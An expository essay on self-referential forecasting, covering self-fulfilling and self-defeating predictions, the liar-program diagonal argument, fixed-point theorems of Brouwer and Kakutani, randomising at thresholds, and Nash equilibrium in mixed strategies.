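# Randomisation and fixed points in self-referential prediction

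## What makes a forecast circular

Self-referential prediction means forecasting events that depend on the forecast. The dependence arises because people hear forecasts and act on them. A published poll can change how people vote, and a forecast of recession can lead a government to take measures that prevent the recession. By contrast, Merton (1948) remarked in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. People often make forecasts in order to change the outcome. For example, Perdomo (2025) observes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that we predict disease in order to cure it.

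Economists and sociologists have argued since the 1920s over whether a public forecast of such events can be correct. Game theorists and computer scientists met much the same difficulty when they asked whether one program can predict another that is predicting it.

### A poll that moves voters

Suppose a polling firm publishes a probability p that candidate A will beat candidate B in an election, and some voters change their plans after reading it. The *response function* r gives A's true probability of winning, r(p), after the firm publishes p. If nobody reacts to the forecast, r is constant. If people do react, publishing the forecast changes the probability the firm is trying to predict. A forecast is *consistent* if it is still correct after publication, that is, if r(p) = p. Such a value of p is called a fixed point of r.

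Which way voters move is an empirical question. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes a bandwagon effect, in which votes shift towards the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they shift towards the trailing one. Published studies differ on how strong each effect is. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) similarly distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. His examples are bank runs for trackers and traffic jams for hermits.

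Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if the firm published nothing, and that an underdog effect changes this probability to r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p when the firm publishes a forecast p. If the firm publishes its private estimate of 0.75, A's supporters relax, B's supporters turn out, and A's chance drops to 0.9 − 0.375 = 0.525, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. If the firm published 0.6 instead, A's chance would become 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the forecast would be correct, although 0.6 would be wrong if the firm kept it private.

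The notation above makes two familiar terms precise. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it come true. Here, a forecast p is *self-fulfilling* if r(p) = p but p differs from the probability the event would have had if no forecast had been published. It is *self-defeating* if it matches that probability but r(p) ≠ p. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy". The firm's 0.75 is self-defeating and its 0.6 is self-fulfilling, even though the voters who react are all contrarians. People also use the two terms more loosely, for responses that push the event towards the forecast or away from it.

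Merton's main illustration was a bank run in 1932, in which depositors at a solvent bank hear a rumour that it is insolvent, queue to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. Now let p be the published probability of failure, and suppose that depositors run if p is at least 0.3 and stay at home otherwise. Their behaviour switches at this *threshold*, so r(p) = 0 when p is below 0.3 and r(p) = 1 otherwise. Both 0 and 1 are consistent forecasts, because the bank survives if the forecaster announces 0 and fails if the forecaster announces 1.

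Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightens Merton's definition with two tests. First, a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which in the present terms means that r must not be flat. Second, at least some of the people involved must misread the cause, as depositors do when they conclude that the bank was unsound all along. Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect others to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the convention as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The second test matters to a sociologist but does not affect whether a forecast is consistent, which depends only on r.

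Merton discussed the self-defeating case only in a footnote, and Biggs excluded it for lack of space. It is harder than the self-fulfilling case, because there may be no definite forecast that remains correct once announced.

### A program that does the opposite

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015), a paper on the foundations of game theory, describes the cleanest example of a circular forecast, a program modelled on the liar's paradox. The program returns 0 if it returns 1, and returns 1 otherwise.

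Suppose someone has written a perfect predictor, a procedure that takes the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1 and reports, correctly and in finite time, which it will output. We can then build the liar program as follows.

1. It obtains a copy of its own text. This sounds suspicious but is harmless: a standard result in computability theory, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that programs can refer to their own code.
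2. It runs the predictor on that text.
3. If the predictor reports 1, the program outputs 0. If the predictor reports 0, the program outputs 1.

The predictor can report only 1 or 0. If it reports 1, the program outputs 0, and if it reports 0, the program outputs 1, so either report is false. A predictor that never reports leaves the liar program waiting, and fails because it makes no prediction. The argument assumes nothing about how the predictor works, so it refutes every candidate. Logicians use the term *diagonalisation* for this method of refuting a would-be predictor by building a case that consults it and does the opposite.

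The liar program prints a digit and stops, and anyone watching can read the digit off the screen. A contradiction arises only for a predictor that the program can consult. The response function has r(1) = 0 and r(0) = 1, so neither definite answer is a fixed point.

### Two players who can read each other's code

The liar program was built to cause trouble, but such cases also arise without design as soon as two agents have opposed interests. In the game of *matching pennies*, each of two players chooses heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar. If they differ, the second player wins. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code. Each player then definitely plays either heads or tails, so there are four possible outcomes, and by assumption each player can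 work out what the other will play.

| First player | Second player | Winner | Who would have chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | first | second |
| heads | tails | second | first |
| tails | tails | first | second |
| tails | heads | second | first |

In every row, one player foresaw the other's choice and still lost, though switching would have won the dollar. A perfect predictor who wants to win would not do that, so none of the four outcomes is possible. The second player is in effect a liar program that contradicts the first player's prediction in order to win money.

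If two players each try to predict the other by running the other's code, neither simulation finishes. The first player's code runs the second's, which runs the first's again, and so on without end, and each simulation needs a result from the one inside it. Faster hardware only gets through the levels more quickly. A player could stop the simulation after a million steps, but would then have to guess the result.

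The economist Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, identified this as a limit on the idea of perfect rationality. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines the players exchanging numbers that encode their complete designs before the game begins. A universal machine, which can run any program, can then predict the others, but Binmore wrote that it cannot predict them perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is unattainable.

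The standard candidate for a stronger predictor is a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines, for any ordinary program, whether it ever stops. No ordinary program can do this. To predict whether a program outputs 1, one writes a second program that runs the first and stops only if the output is 1, then uses the oracle to check whether the second program stops. But a player with a halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program. If both players have the oracle, each can predict any ordinary program, but in general neither can predict the other. A more powerful oracle could cover programs that use the first one, but players using the new oracle would be outside its range.

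Making the predictor more powerful doesn't help, because the liar argument doesn't depend on its power. The argument requires only that the program can consult the predictor and that the predictor gives one definite answer to each question. Dropping the first condition removes the puzzle, but it also excludes the case of interest, in which the forecast is public or the opponents are equals. Dropping the second is more promising, and Fallenstein and colleagues do this by letting the predictor answer certain questions at random.

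Game theory had allowed for chance long before, and the rest of this report uses a few of its terms. A *pure strategy* is a choice of one action, such as heads. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's available actions, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponents are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own.

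The table shows that matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has exactly one in mixed strategies. Suppose the second player plays heads with probability q. The first player wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails, so heads is the best response when q is above 0.5 and tails when q is below it. At exactly 0.5, both do equally well, and any mixture of them is a best response. The second player's incentives are the reverse, with the same threshold. The only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is therefore for both to play heads with probability 0.5. Classical game theory assumes that players can randomise, but does not explain where the randomness would come from if the players are programs like any others in the world.

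### Morgenstern's challenge

A literary version of matching pennies predates the theory of Nash equilibrium. Sherlock Holmes, fleeing Professor Moriarty by train, must choose whether to ride to Dover or get off at a station on the way. Moriarty wants to get off at the same station as Holmes, who wants to avoid him. The economist Oskar Morgenstern used the chase in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), where he argued that correct public forecasts of the economy are in general impossible.

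The historian Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, separates two arguments in Morgenstern's book. First, Morgenstern thought an economy was too complex to show the regular patterns that the forecasters at Harvard, where he had been working, believed they could see. Better data or models might in principle solve that problem. Second, he argued that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", which no improvement in data would change. Holmes and Moriarty each try to outguess the other without end, and he thought the problem was worse in an economy, which has far more than two participants.

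He also held that "every forecast must become true, otherwise it is entirely worthless" (quoted in Lenel, Köster and Fritsche, 2020, *Futures Past*). One response is to drop this standard. The sociologist Werner Reichmann, whose work they discuss, holds that "true" and "false" are the wrong categories for judging economic forecasts, because forecasts influence the variables they predict. The other response is to look for a forecast that meets the standard.

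The polling firm example illustrates Morgenstern's pessimism. The firm learns that publishing 0.75 will bring A's chance down to 0.525, so it prepares to publish 0.525. But voters would react to that number too, and A's chance would be 0.6375. Publishing 0.6375 would give about 0.581, so that forecast would also be wrong, as would each further adjustment. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, say the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible originally came from this regress.

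In this example the adjustments converge on 0.6, but a consistent forecast can exist without such convergence. The philosopher Roger Buck thought an earlier theorem of Grunberg and Modigliani relied on convergence, and they replied that he had misunderstood it. If r(p) = 1 − p, a firm that starts from 0.75 moves to 0.25, then back to 0.75, and never settles. Yet 0.5 is consistent, and the firm could have published it on the first day. Repeated adjustment is only one way to search for a consistent forecast, so its failure does not show that none exists.

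In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a consistent forecast exists whenever the response is continuous and bounded. Not everyone accepts that this refutes Morgenstern's argument. *Expectations and reflexiveness* (2006), a chapter that reconstructs the argument, concludes that the replies to it either fail or supply new explanations of why forecasts go wrong. Palacio-Vera objects that in practice the forecaster has to know the response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the voters in the example move A's chance only half as far from 0.75 as before, r(p) becomes 0.825 − 0.25p and the consistent forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.66. A firm that misjudged its own credibility would therefore publish the wrong number even if its calculations were correct.

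The forecaster therefore first writes down r, which gives what would happen after every possible forecast, including those nobody intends to give. The forecaster then looks for a forecast that r returns unchanged. When several events depend on several forecasts, as in matching pennies, p and r(p) are lists of numbers instead of single numbers. Finding the solution took one line of algebra for the polling firm. For the liar program, both definite answers are already ruled out, so any solution must be an answer of some other kind.

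## Checking whether a single number is already consistent

If a program outputs only 0 or 1, its predictor has just two possible reports, but a forecaster who publishes a probability can choose any number from 0 to 1. One of these numbers is often consistent even when 0 and 1 are not. We can usually tell from the shape of r that such a number exists without calculating it.

### The diagonal test

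Suppose a graph of r has the forecast p along the bottom and the true probability r(p) up the side. A forecast is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal line on which the two are equal. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the graph cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If r is *continuous*, which means that its graph has no jumps, the graph must therefore meet the diagonal at least once.

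To prove this, let g(p) = r(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast. Then g(0) = r(0) is at least 0, and g(1) = r(1) − 1 is at most 0. Since r is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function cannot change sign without equalling zero. So g(p) = 0 for some p, which means r(p) = p.

Arnold (2003) notes in *Understanding Fixed Point Theorems* that if r(0) is above 0 and r(1) is below 1, the graph of r crosses the diagonal an odd number of times, because it starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Each crossing is a consistent forecast, and so is any point where the graph touches the diagonal without crossing.

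A forecast of several events is a list of numbers, so it requires a theorem about lists. *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* states that if X is a non-empty, compact, convex set of such lists, and f is a continuous function from X to itself, then f(x) = x for some x in X. *Compact* means that X is bounded and includes its own boundary, and *convex* means that X contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible probability forecasts for a three-candidate race form a triangle, which meets both conditions. A ring is not convex, because of its hole, and rotating it by a quarter turn is a continuous function with no fixed point.

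Arnold's proof extends the one-dimensional argument. Suppose a forecaster announces p₁ and p₂ for two events, and each event's true probability depends on both numbers. For any fixed p₂, the argument above shows that at least one value of p₁ is correct for the first event. As p₂ rises from 0 to 1, these values of p₁ move continuously, except that two of them may merge and vanish, or a new pair may appear. Because their number is odd, they can never all vanish in pairs, and Arnold shows that at least one unbroken curve of them runs from p₂ = 0 to p₂ = 1. The first forecast is correct everywhere on that curve. At the start of the curve, p₂ is 0, which is no higher than the second event's true probability, and at the end it is 1, which is no lower. So at some point on the curve, the second forecast is correct too.

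### Elections and prices

Herbert Simon applied Brouwer's theorem to election polls in 1954. According to Perdomo, he had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Simon asked whether a forecaster who allows for voters' reactions is caught in a "vicious circle". He answered no, because in principle the forecaster can always choose a figure that will match the result even after voters have reacted to it (quoted in Velupillai, 2007, *Variations on the Theme of Conning in Mathematical Economics*). Vote shares are bounded between 0 and 100%, so Simon had to assume only continuity, meaning that a small change in the published figure produces a small change in the result.

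Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity. Beth Allen and James Jordan explain in their survey, *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998), that producers who expect a large price rise plan to supply more, which makes the rise smaller than they expected. Let P be the announced price and R(P) the price that results. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that if R is continuous and bounded, then R(P) = P for at least one P. Boundedness has to be assumed because a price has no natural ceiling. Without it, there may be no correct forecast, as would happen if the price always ended up a dollar above the forecast.

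Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is private prediction, which means working out what will happen when nobody announces a forecast. Their theorem assumes this problem is already solved, since R comes from a complete set of equations for the market. Perdomo also points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but did not address how to find it efficiently.

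### Three response functions

Let r(p) = 0.75 − 0.5p. Setting r(p) = p gives 1.5p = 0.75, so the only consistent forecast is 0.5. Suppose a polling firm starts from 0.9 and keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the forecast would bring about. The forecast moves to 0.3, then 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525. Each correction overshoots 0.5 but halves the distance to it, because r has a slope of −0.5.

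Now suppose voters react three times as strongly, so that r(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, with values above 1 replaced by 1 and values below 0 replaced by 0. The only consistent forecast is still 0.5, but each correction now multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 1.5. A firm that starts from 0.6 moves to 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, and then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Every start other than 0.5 ends in this cycle.

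The firm can avoid the cycle by moving only halfway to the new figure each time. From 0.6 it then goes to 0.475 and next to about 0.506. Palacio-Vera finds the same contrast in a model where the public does the correcting. In a group made up entirely of contrarians, whom he calls hermits, behaviour oscillates forever if people fully correct their last error, but the oscillations die away if they correct only part of it.

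For the third example, suppose a committee of three decides on a proposal by majority vote. Someone publishes a probability p of approval, and each member, wanting to be on the winning side, independently votes yes with probability p. The chance of at least two yes votes is r(p) = 3p² − 2p³. This equals p at 0, 0.5 and 1, so there are three consistent forecasts. If the forecaster starts at 0.4 and repeatedly replaces p with r(p), the forecasts become 0.352, 0.284 and 0.197, and approach 0. From 0.6 they approach 1, and they reach 0.5 only if the forecaster starts there.

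Continuity therefore guarantees that a consistent forecast exists, but not that it is the only one or that the forecaster can find it. There is only one if r never rises, as when everyone who reacts is a contrarian, because r(p) − p then always falls as p increases and can equal zero only once. A forecaster who can calculate r can find a consistent forecast without repeated correction. If r(0.5) is above 0.5, the graph must meet the diagonal between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5. Testing the midpoint of the remaining interval in the same way halves it again, and ten halvings locate a consistent forecast to within 0.001.

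Halving does not carry over to several forecasts at once. *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem is Unstable* (2009) points out that Brouwer's proof does not construct the fixed point, even though he founded intuitionism, which insists on explicit constructions in mathematics. Velupillai cites a stronger result from the logician Georg Kreisel. In two or more dimensions, a computer can calculate some functions to any accuracy but cannot do the same for their fixed points. This matters less in practice because a computer can still search a fine grid for a forecast that misses the outcome by less than any chosen margin, although that forecast may be far from an exactly consistent one.

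Velupillai proposes replacing Brouwer's theorem with Kleene's first recursion theorem, a theorem about programs, so that proving a solution exists also shows how to compute it. But the solution may be a function that returns no value for some inputs. For the liar program, the function returns no value, so the forecaster has no forecast to publish.

### Finite electorates

Velupillai discusses an exchange in which the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon treating votes as continuous. An electorate has finitely many members, so the vote share moves in steps, and Brouwer's theorem does not cover functions that jump. Barrow (1998) made the same objection in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

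They are right about exact vote shares. If the electorate consists of one voter who always defies the forecast, the share is either 0 or 1 and the forecaster can never predict it correctly. In a large electorate, the error of the best forecast depends on how widely voters' thresholds are spread. If a million people vote and each switches sides at a different published figure, r never jumps by more than one vote in a million, and some forecast is correct to within a single vote. If 300,000 of them switch at the same figure, r can jump by 0.3, and even the best forecast may miss by 0.15.

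The objection is weaker when the forecast is a probability. The committee above has only three members, each voting yes or no, but 3p² − 2p³ is continuous because a small change in the forecast only slightly changes the probability of each vote.

Aubert also held that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible. He thought the proof was redundant too, since experience already shows that public election forecasts can come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, another critique of Simon, likewise argues that the real burden of his proof is not mathematical. Continuity is indeed a claim about voters, which no theorem can establish, but Simon needed only a conditional result to answer the argument that the circle itself makes a correct public forecast impossible: if reactions are continuous, a correct forecast exists. Past successes cannot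 replace the proof, since a forecast may have come true because few voters paid attention to it. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, makes the more modest claim that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct public prediction exists in concept.

### Forecasters who do not know the response

Palacio-Vera's objection that the forecaster must know r, including how far people will believe the forecast, matters more in practice. A firm that publishes p because it thinks r(p) = p will miss by exactly its error about r(p). A small change in r can move the consistent forecast much further. If r(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, the consistent forecast is 0.5, and adding 0.01 to r moves it to 0.6. But a firm that overlooked this change and published 0.5 would miss by only 0.01.

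Errors can do more harm when a market repeats. Palacio-Vera describes how the economist K. W. Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964, using a model of farm prices. In that model, the price fluctuates less and less and settles at its equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect, but never reaches it if the forecast is imperfect.

Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that forecasters know how far people believe them. A large group of hermits and crowd-following trackers repeatedly choose between two actions and revise their expectations after each round. If the group includes enough hermits, and people correct only part of each error, behaviour settles at a level that depends on their incentives and not on what they first expected. A forecaster who announces that level will eventually be right, however few people believe the announcement. If everyone is a tracker,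 an announcement comes true when people fully believe it, but partial belief can spoil it. In his example, the forecaster announces that 7/8 of the group will cooperate, knowing that the true figure will be half of whatever the announcement is. The public forecast is wrong, but a private forecast of 7/16 is right. (On this rule, an announcement of 0 would still be correct.)

He concludes that Grunberg and Modigliani's results are valid only when a significant proportion of the group are hermits. This is too strong as a claim about whether a consistent forecast exists, because every forecast is consistent in a group of fully trusting trackers. His forecasts are also for the level that behaviour reaches after many rounds, whereas an election happens once. He adds that the equilibrium must be unique and stable, and that the group must reach it before it shifts. He acknowledges that his model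 leaves out threshold effects.

### Where continuity fails

Continuity can fail even in markets that look ordinary. In *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in a model of trade under uncertainty unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Allen and Jordan discuss a related idea, the *rational expectations equilibrium*, in which traders correctly understand what prices reveal, and give a simple example in which none exists.

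Such a failure can have the same structure as the liar program. Suppose a good will turn out to be either valuable or worthless, some traders know which, and the others try to infer it from the price. If the others can infer it, their purchases may bring the price to the same level in both cases, so that it reveals nothing. If they cannot, the price may differ between the two cases and so reveal the answer. The discontinuity arises because a one-cent difference between the two prices reveals as much as a ten-dollar difference, but identical prices reveal nothing. Allen and Jordan also report that such failures are exceptional in smooth economies that meet certain further conditions.

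Even with a single event and a single threshold, there may be no consistent number to publish. Suppose a river agency publishes a probability p that a town will flood, and the town puts up barriers if p is above 0.6 but not if p is below it. The chance of a flood is 0.8 without barriers and 0.3 with them. The true probability r(p) is therefore 0.8 when p is below 0.6 and 0.3 when p is above it, so every forecast below 0.6 is too low and every forecast above 0.6 is too high. If the agency publishes exactly 0.6, the true probability is 0.3 or 0.8, depending on whether the town acts. Any number the agency publishes is wrong by at least 0.2.

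A consistent forecast may not exist if r jumps downward across the diagonal. Upward jumps are harmless, and if every jump in r is upward, a consistent forecast always exists. In the bank-run example, r jumps from 0 to 1, and both of those forecasts are consistent. A downward jump that stays on one side of the diagonal is also harmless. If the chance of a flood without barriers were 0.5, the agency could publish 0.5, the town would do nothing, and the forecast would be correct.

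If the chance of a flood drops steeply but continuously as the forecast rises, some forecast is still consistent. Suppose the town built more of its barriers as the forecast rose from 0.59 to 0.61, so that the chance of a flood fell in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.3. A forecast of about 0.598 would then be consistent, although rounding it to 0.60 would lower the true probability to 0.55. If the chance instead jumps from 0.8 to 0.3 at a forecast of 0.6, no forecast is consistent unless the town decides at random, with suitable odds, whether to build the barriers when the forecast is exactly 0.6.

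## Randomising at the threshold when no single number works

The river agency has no correct number to publish because the chance of a flood drops from 0.8 to 0.3 at a forecast of 0.6, and the diagonal passes through the gap in the graph.

Now let the town decide at random when the forecast is exactly 0.6, and behave as before after any other forecast. At 0.6 it leaves its barriers in storage with some fixed probability q, so the chance of a flood is 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q). Depending on q, this can be any number from 0.3 to 0.8. The graph gains a vertical segment that fills the gap, and the diagonal crosses the segment at a height of 0.6. Solving 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.6 gives q = 0.6, so a forecast of 0.6 is correct if the town then leaves its barriers in storage with probability 0.6.

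*Mixing at the threshold* means answering "above" or "below" at random, with fixed odds, when the probability equals the threshold exactly. It turns r into a *set-valued map*, which assigns each point a set of permitted values instead of one value. After a forecast of 0.5, only 0.8 is permitted, but after a forecast of 0.6, every value from 0.3 to 0.8 is permitted. A forecast p is now consistent if p is among the values permitted at p.

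The 0.6 is the chance of a flood at publication, before the town draws lots. Afterwards the chance is 0.8 or 0.3, and anyone who knows what the town decided can make a better forecast. The town randomises at only one forecast. If it could choose any odds after any forecast, it could make every number from 0.3 to 0.8 correct, and requiring consistency would hardly narrow the agency's choice.

### Downward and upward jumps

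Suppose the true probability is a after any forecast below a threshold t, and b after any forecast above it. If people who read a forecast of exactly t treat it as "below" with probability q, the forecast is consistent when qa + (1 − q)b = t, which gives

q = (t − b) / (a − b).

This lies between 0 and 1 whenever t lies between a and b. In the flood example q equals the threshold only by coincidence. If better barriers cut the chance of a flood to 0.1 instead of 0.3, q would be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The consistent forecast would still be 0.6, because the town would put the barriers up less often, and its residents would be no safer. The town would have to lower its threshold to lower the consistent forecast.

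A liar program can also use a threshold. Suppose it queries a predictor on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. Its response jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5, so the formula gives a probability of one half. Fallenstein and colleagues resolve the paradox this way, with a predictor that may answer at random only when the probability equals the threshold.

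In both cases the jump is downward and crosses the diagonal, so a is above t and b is below it. Every forecast above or below t is then wrong, so mixing at t is the only solution. At an upward jump across the diagonal, a and b are both consistent forecasts, and mixing adds a third. In the bank-run example, where the threshold is 0.3, forecasts of 0 and 1 are correct, and so is a forecast of 0.3 if the depositors, acting together, run with probability 0.3.

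The third solution is fragile. If a forecaster starts near 0.3 and keeps moving the forecast a little towards the truth, the forecast drifts away from 0.3. At 0.29 nobody runs, so the forecaster lowers the figure, and at 0.31 everybody runs, so the forecaster raises it. In the flood example, the same small corrections lead back to 0.6, because the true probability is higher than the forecast when the forecast is below the threshold and lower when it is above. The third solution also responds oddly to change. If depositors became calmer and ran only when the forecast was above 0.4, it would require them to run more often, with probability 0.4.

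### Replacing the jump with a steep ramp

A forecaster can reach the same odds without set-valued maps, by making the earlier ramp from 0.59 to 0.61 steeper and steeper. Let the chance of a flood fall in a straight line from 0.8 at a forecast of 0.6 − ε to 0.3 at a forecast of 0.6 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The ramp has width 2ε, and Brouwer's theorem applies because r is continuous. Solving r(p) = p on the ramp gives

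p = 0.6 − 0.2ε / (1 + 4ε).

Every height on the ramp is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.3. The table shows the weights at the consistent forecast as the ramp gets steeper.

| ε | Consistent forecast | Weight on 0.8 | Weight on 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5857 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 0.01 | 0.5981 | 0.596 | 0.404 |
| 0.001 | 0.5998 | 0.5996 | 0.4004 |

As ε goes to 0, the weights converge to 0.6 and 0.4, the odds found above. This holds for any continuous ramp of this width, even one that isn't straight. A consistent forecast p is within ε of 0.6, so the weight on 0.8, which is (p − 0.3)/0.5, is within 2ε of 0.6.

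With a ramp, the agency has to publish an exact figure, since rounding it to 0.6 would make the forecast wrong. If the town decides at random instead, the agency can publish a round number, but the town has to use the right odds. If the town tossed a fair coin, the chance of a flood would be 0.55.

### Kakutani's theorem

With several forecasts at once, thresholds can interact, so filling each gap separately no longer shows that a solution exists. The theorem in Kakutani's *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (1941) covers this case. Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex set of lists of numbers, and let F assign to each x in X a non-empty, convex subset F(x) of X. If F has a closed graph, then some x in X belongs to F(x).

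A *closed graph* contains all its limit points. This means that if a sequence of forecasts converges to x, and permitted responses to those forecasts converge to y, then y is a permitted response to x. When each F(x) contains a single point, this condition is equivalent to continuity and the theorem reduces to Brouwer's.

Variations on the flood example show why F must meet each condition:

- If the town has no rule at all for a forecast of 0.6, F(0.6) is empty and no forecast is consistent.
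- If the town may do either thing at 0.6 but refuses to draw lots, F(0.6) contains only 0.3 and 0.8. The graph is closed, but F(0.6) is not convex, because it leaves out the values in between, and 0.6 is one of them.
- If the town always tosses a fair coin at 0.6, F(0.6) contains only 0.55. A single point is convex, but the graph is not closed. Forecasts just below 0.6 all lead to 0.8, so a closed graph would have to permit 0.8 at 0.6 as well.

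The last case shows that willingness to randomise is not enough. The town must also be open to whatever odds the solution requires.

The conditions on X are the same as in Brouwer's theorem. Suppose a forecaster may publish any probability below 1 but not 1 itself, so that X is not compact. If r(p) = (1 + p)/2, every permitted forecast is too low. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kakutani theorem* omits the requirement that X be convex, but the rotated ring in the previous section shows that the theorem fails without it.

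Kakutani's proof extends the ramp argument to any number of dimensions. He begins with a triangle, or its equivalent in other dimensions.

1. He divides the triangle into small cells and picks any permitted response at each corner of each cell.
2. Inside each cell he fills in the responses by weighted averaging. This gives a continuous function, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The fixed point is a weighted average of the responses he picked at the corners of its cell.
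3. He repeats this with finer and finer cells. Some sequence of these fixed points converges to a point x, and he chooses it so that the corner responses and their weights converge too.
4. The corners themselves close in on x, so the limits of the corner responses all belong to F(x), because the graph is closed. Their weighted average also belongs to F(x), because F(x) is convex. That average is x.

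He then extends the result to every bounded, closed, convex set. Later mathematicians extended it to infinite-dimensional spaces, and forecasts of infinitely many events need this extension.

### From best responses to Nash equilibrium

Nine years later, Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The proof takes less than a page, and Nash credits the mathematician David Gale with the idea of using the theorem.

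Let X be the set of all profiles of mixed strategies. For each profile s, let F(s) be the set of profiles in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies in s. X is compact and convex because a mixed strategy is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. F(s) is never empty, since at least one of a player's finitely many actions must be best. F(s) is also convex, because a player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the separate actions, so any mixture of best responses is also a best response. The graph of F is closed because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so if a sequence of profiles and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the profiles. By Kakutani's theorem, some profile s belongs to F(s). Each strategy in s is then a best response to the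 others, so s is a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second players choose heads. Each player's best response switches when the other's probability of heads is 0.5, so the fixed point of F is the even-odds equilibrium found earlier. F has no other fixed point. If q were above 0.5, p would be 1, which would make q equal to 0. A q below 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction, as does any p other than 0.5.

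Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave another proof, which needs only Brouwer's theorem. He replaced the jump to a best response with a gradual shift. Suppose a player chooses action k with probability c(k), and would gain g(k) by switching to that action entirely, where g(k) counts as 0 if the switch would bring no gain. The player's new probability for action k is

(c(k) + g(k)) / (1 + the sum of all the gains).

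For example, suppose the first player in matching pennies chooses heads with probability 0.5 while the second chooses it with probability 0.7. The first player wins half the time, but would win 70% of the time by always choosing heads. The gain is 0.2, so the new probability of heads is (0.5 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.58.

This adjustment is continuous, so it leaves some profile unchanged. In that profile, each player uses at least one action that does no better than the player's average, so that action's gain is 0. If any of the player's other actions had a positive gain, the denominator would be greater than 1 and the probability of the first action would fall. Since it does not fall, all the gains are 0, no player can do better by switching, and the profile is an equilibrium. Unlike the ramp, this construction gives an exact equilibrium without passing to a limit. Neither of Nash's proofs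 gives a fast way to compute an equilibrium.

### Indifference as a threshold

Nash also showed that a profile is an equilibrium exactly when every player uses only actions that are best against the others' strategies. Players who mix in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between the actions they mix. A player with two actions takes the one with the higher expected payoff, and can use any mixture if the two payoffs are equal. Indifference plays the same role in a game as equality with the threshold does in a forecast.

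| Forecasting an event | Playing a game |
|---|---|
| The published probability | The probabilities of the other players' actions |
| The threshold | The point at which two actions pay equally |
| Mixing at the threshold | A mixed strategy |
| A consistent forecast | A Nash equilibrium |

The town's threshold was a rule it followed, whereas a player's threshold comes from the payoffs. Suppose the first player in matching pennies wins three dollars instead of one when both coins show heads. Heads now pays that player 3q on average and tails pays 1 − q, so the player is indifferent when q is 0.25. The second player's payoffs haven't changed, so p is still 0.5. The bigger prize for the first player changes only the second player's odds, because in equilibrium each player's odds are the ones that make the other indifferent.

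### Why an indifferent player would use the right odds

A player who is indifferent gains nothing from choosing those odds. Zollman (2020) explains in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to mix a better action with a worse one. If the two actions are equally good, then every probability distribution over them is equally good, so rationality never requires this person to toss a coin, let alone one with a particular bias.

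The required probabilities can be very specific. Nash solved a simplified game of poker for three players, in which each player holds one card, either high or low. In the only equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability 0.308. The second player, given the chance, opens on a high card with probability 0.826 and bluffs on a low one with probability 0.044. The second player would do just as well by never bluffing if the others kept to their strategies, but those strategies would then no longer be best responses.

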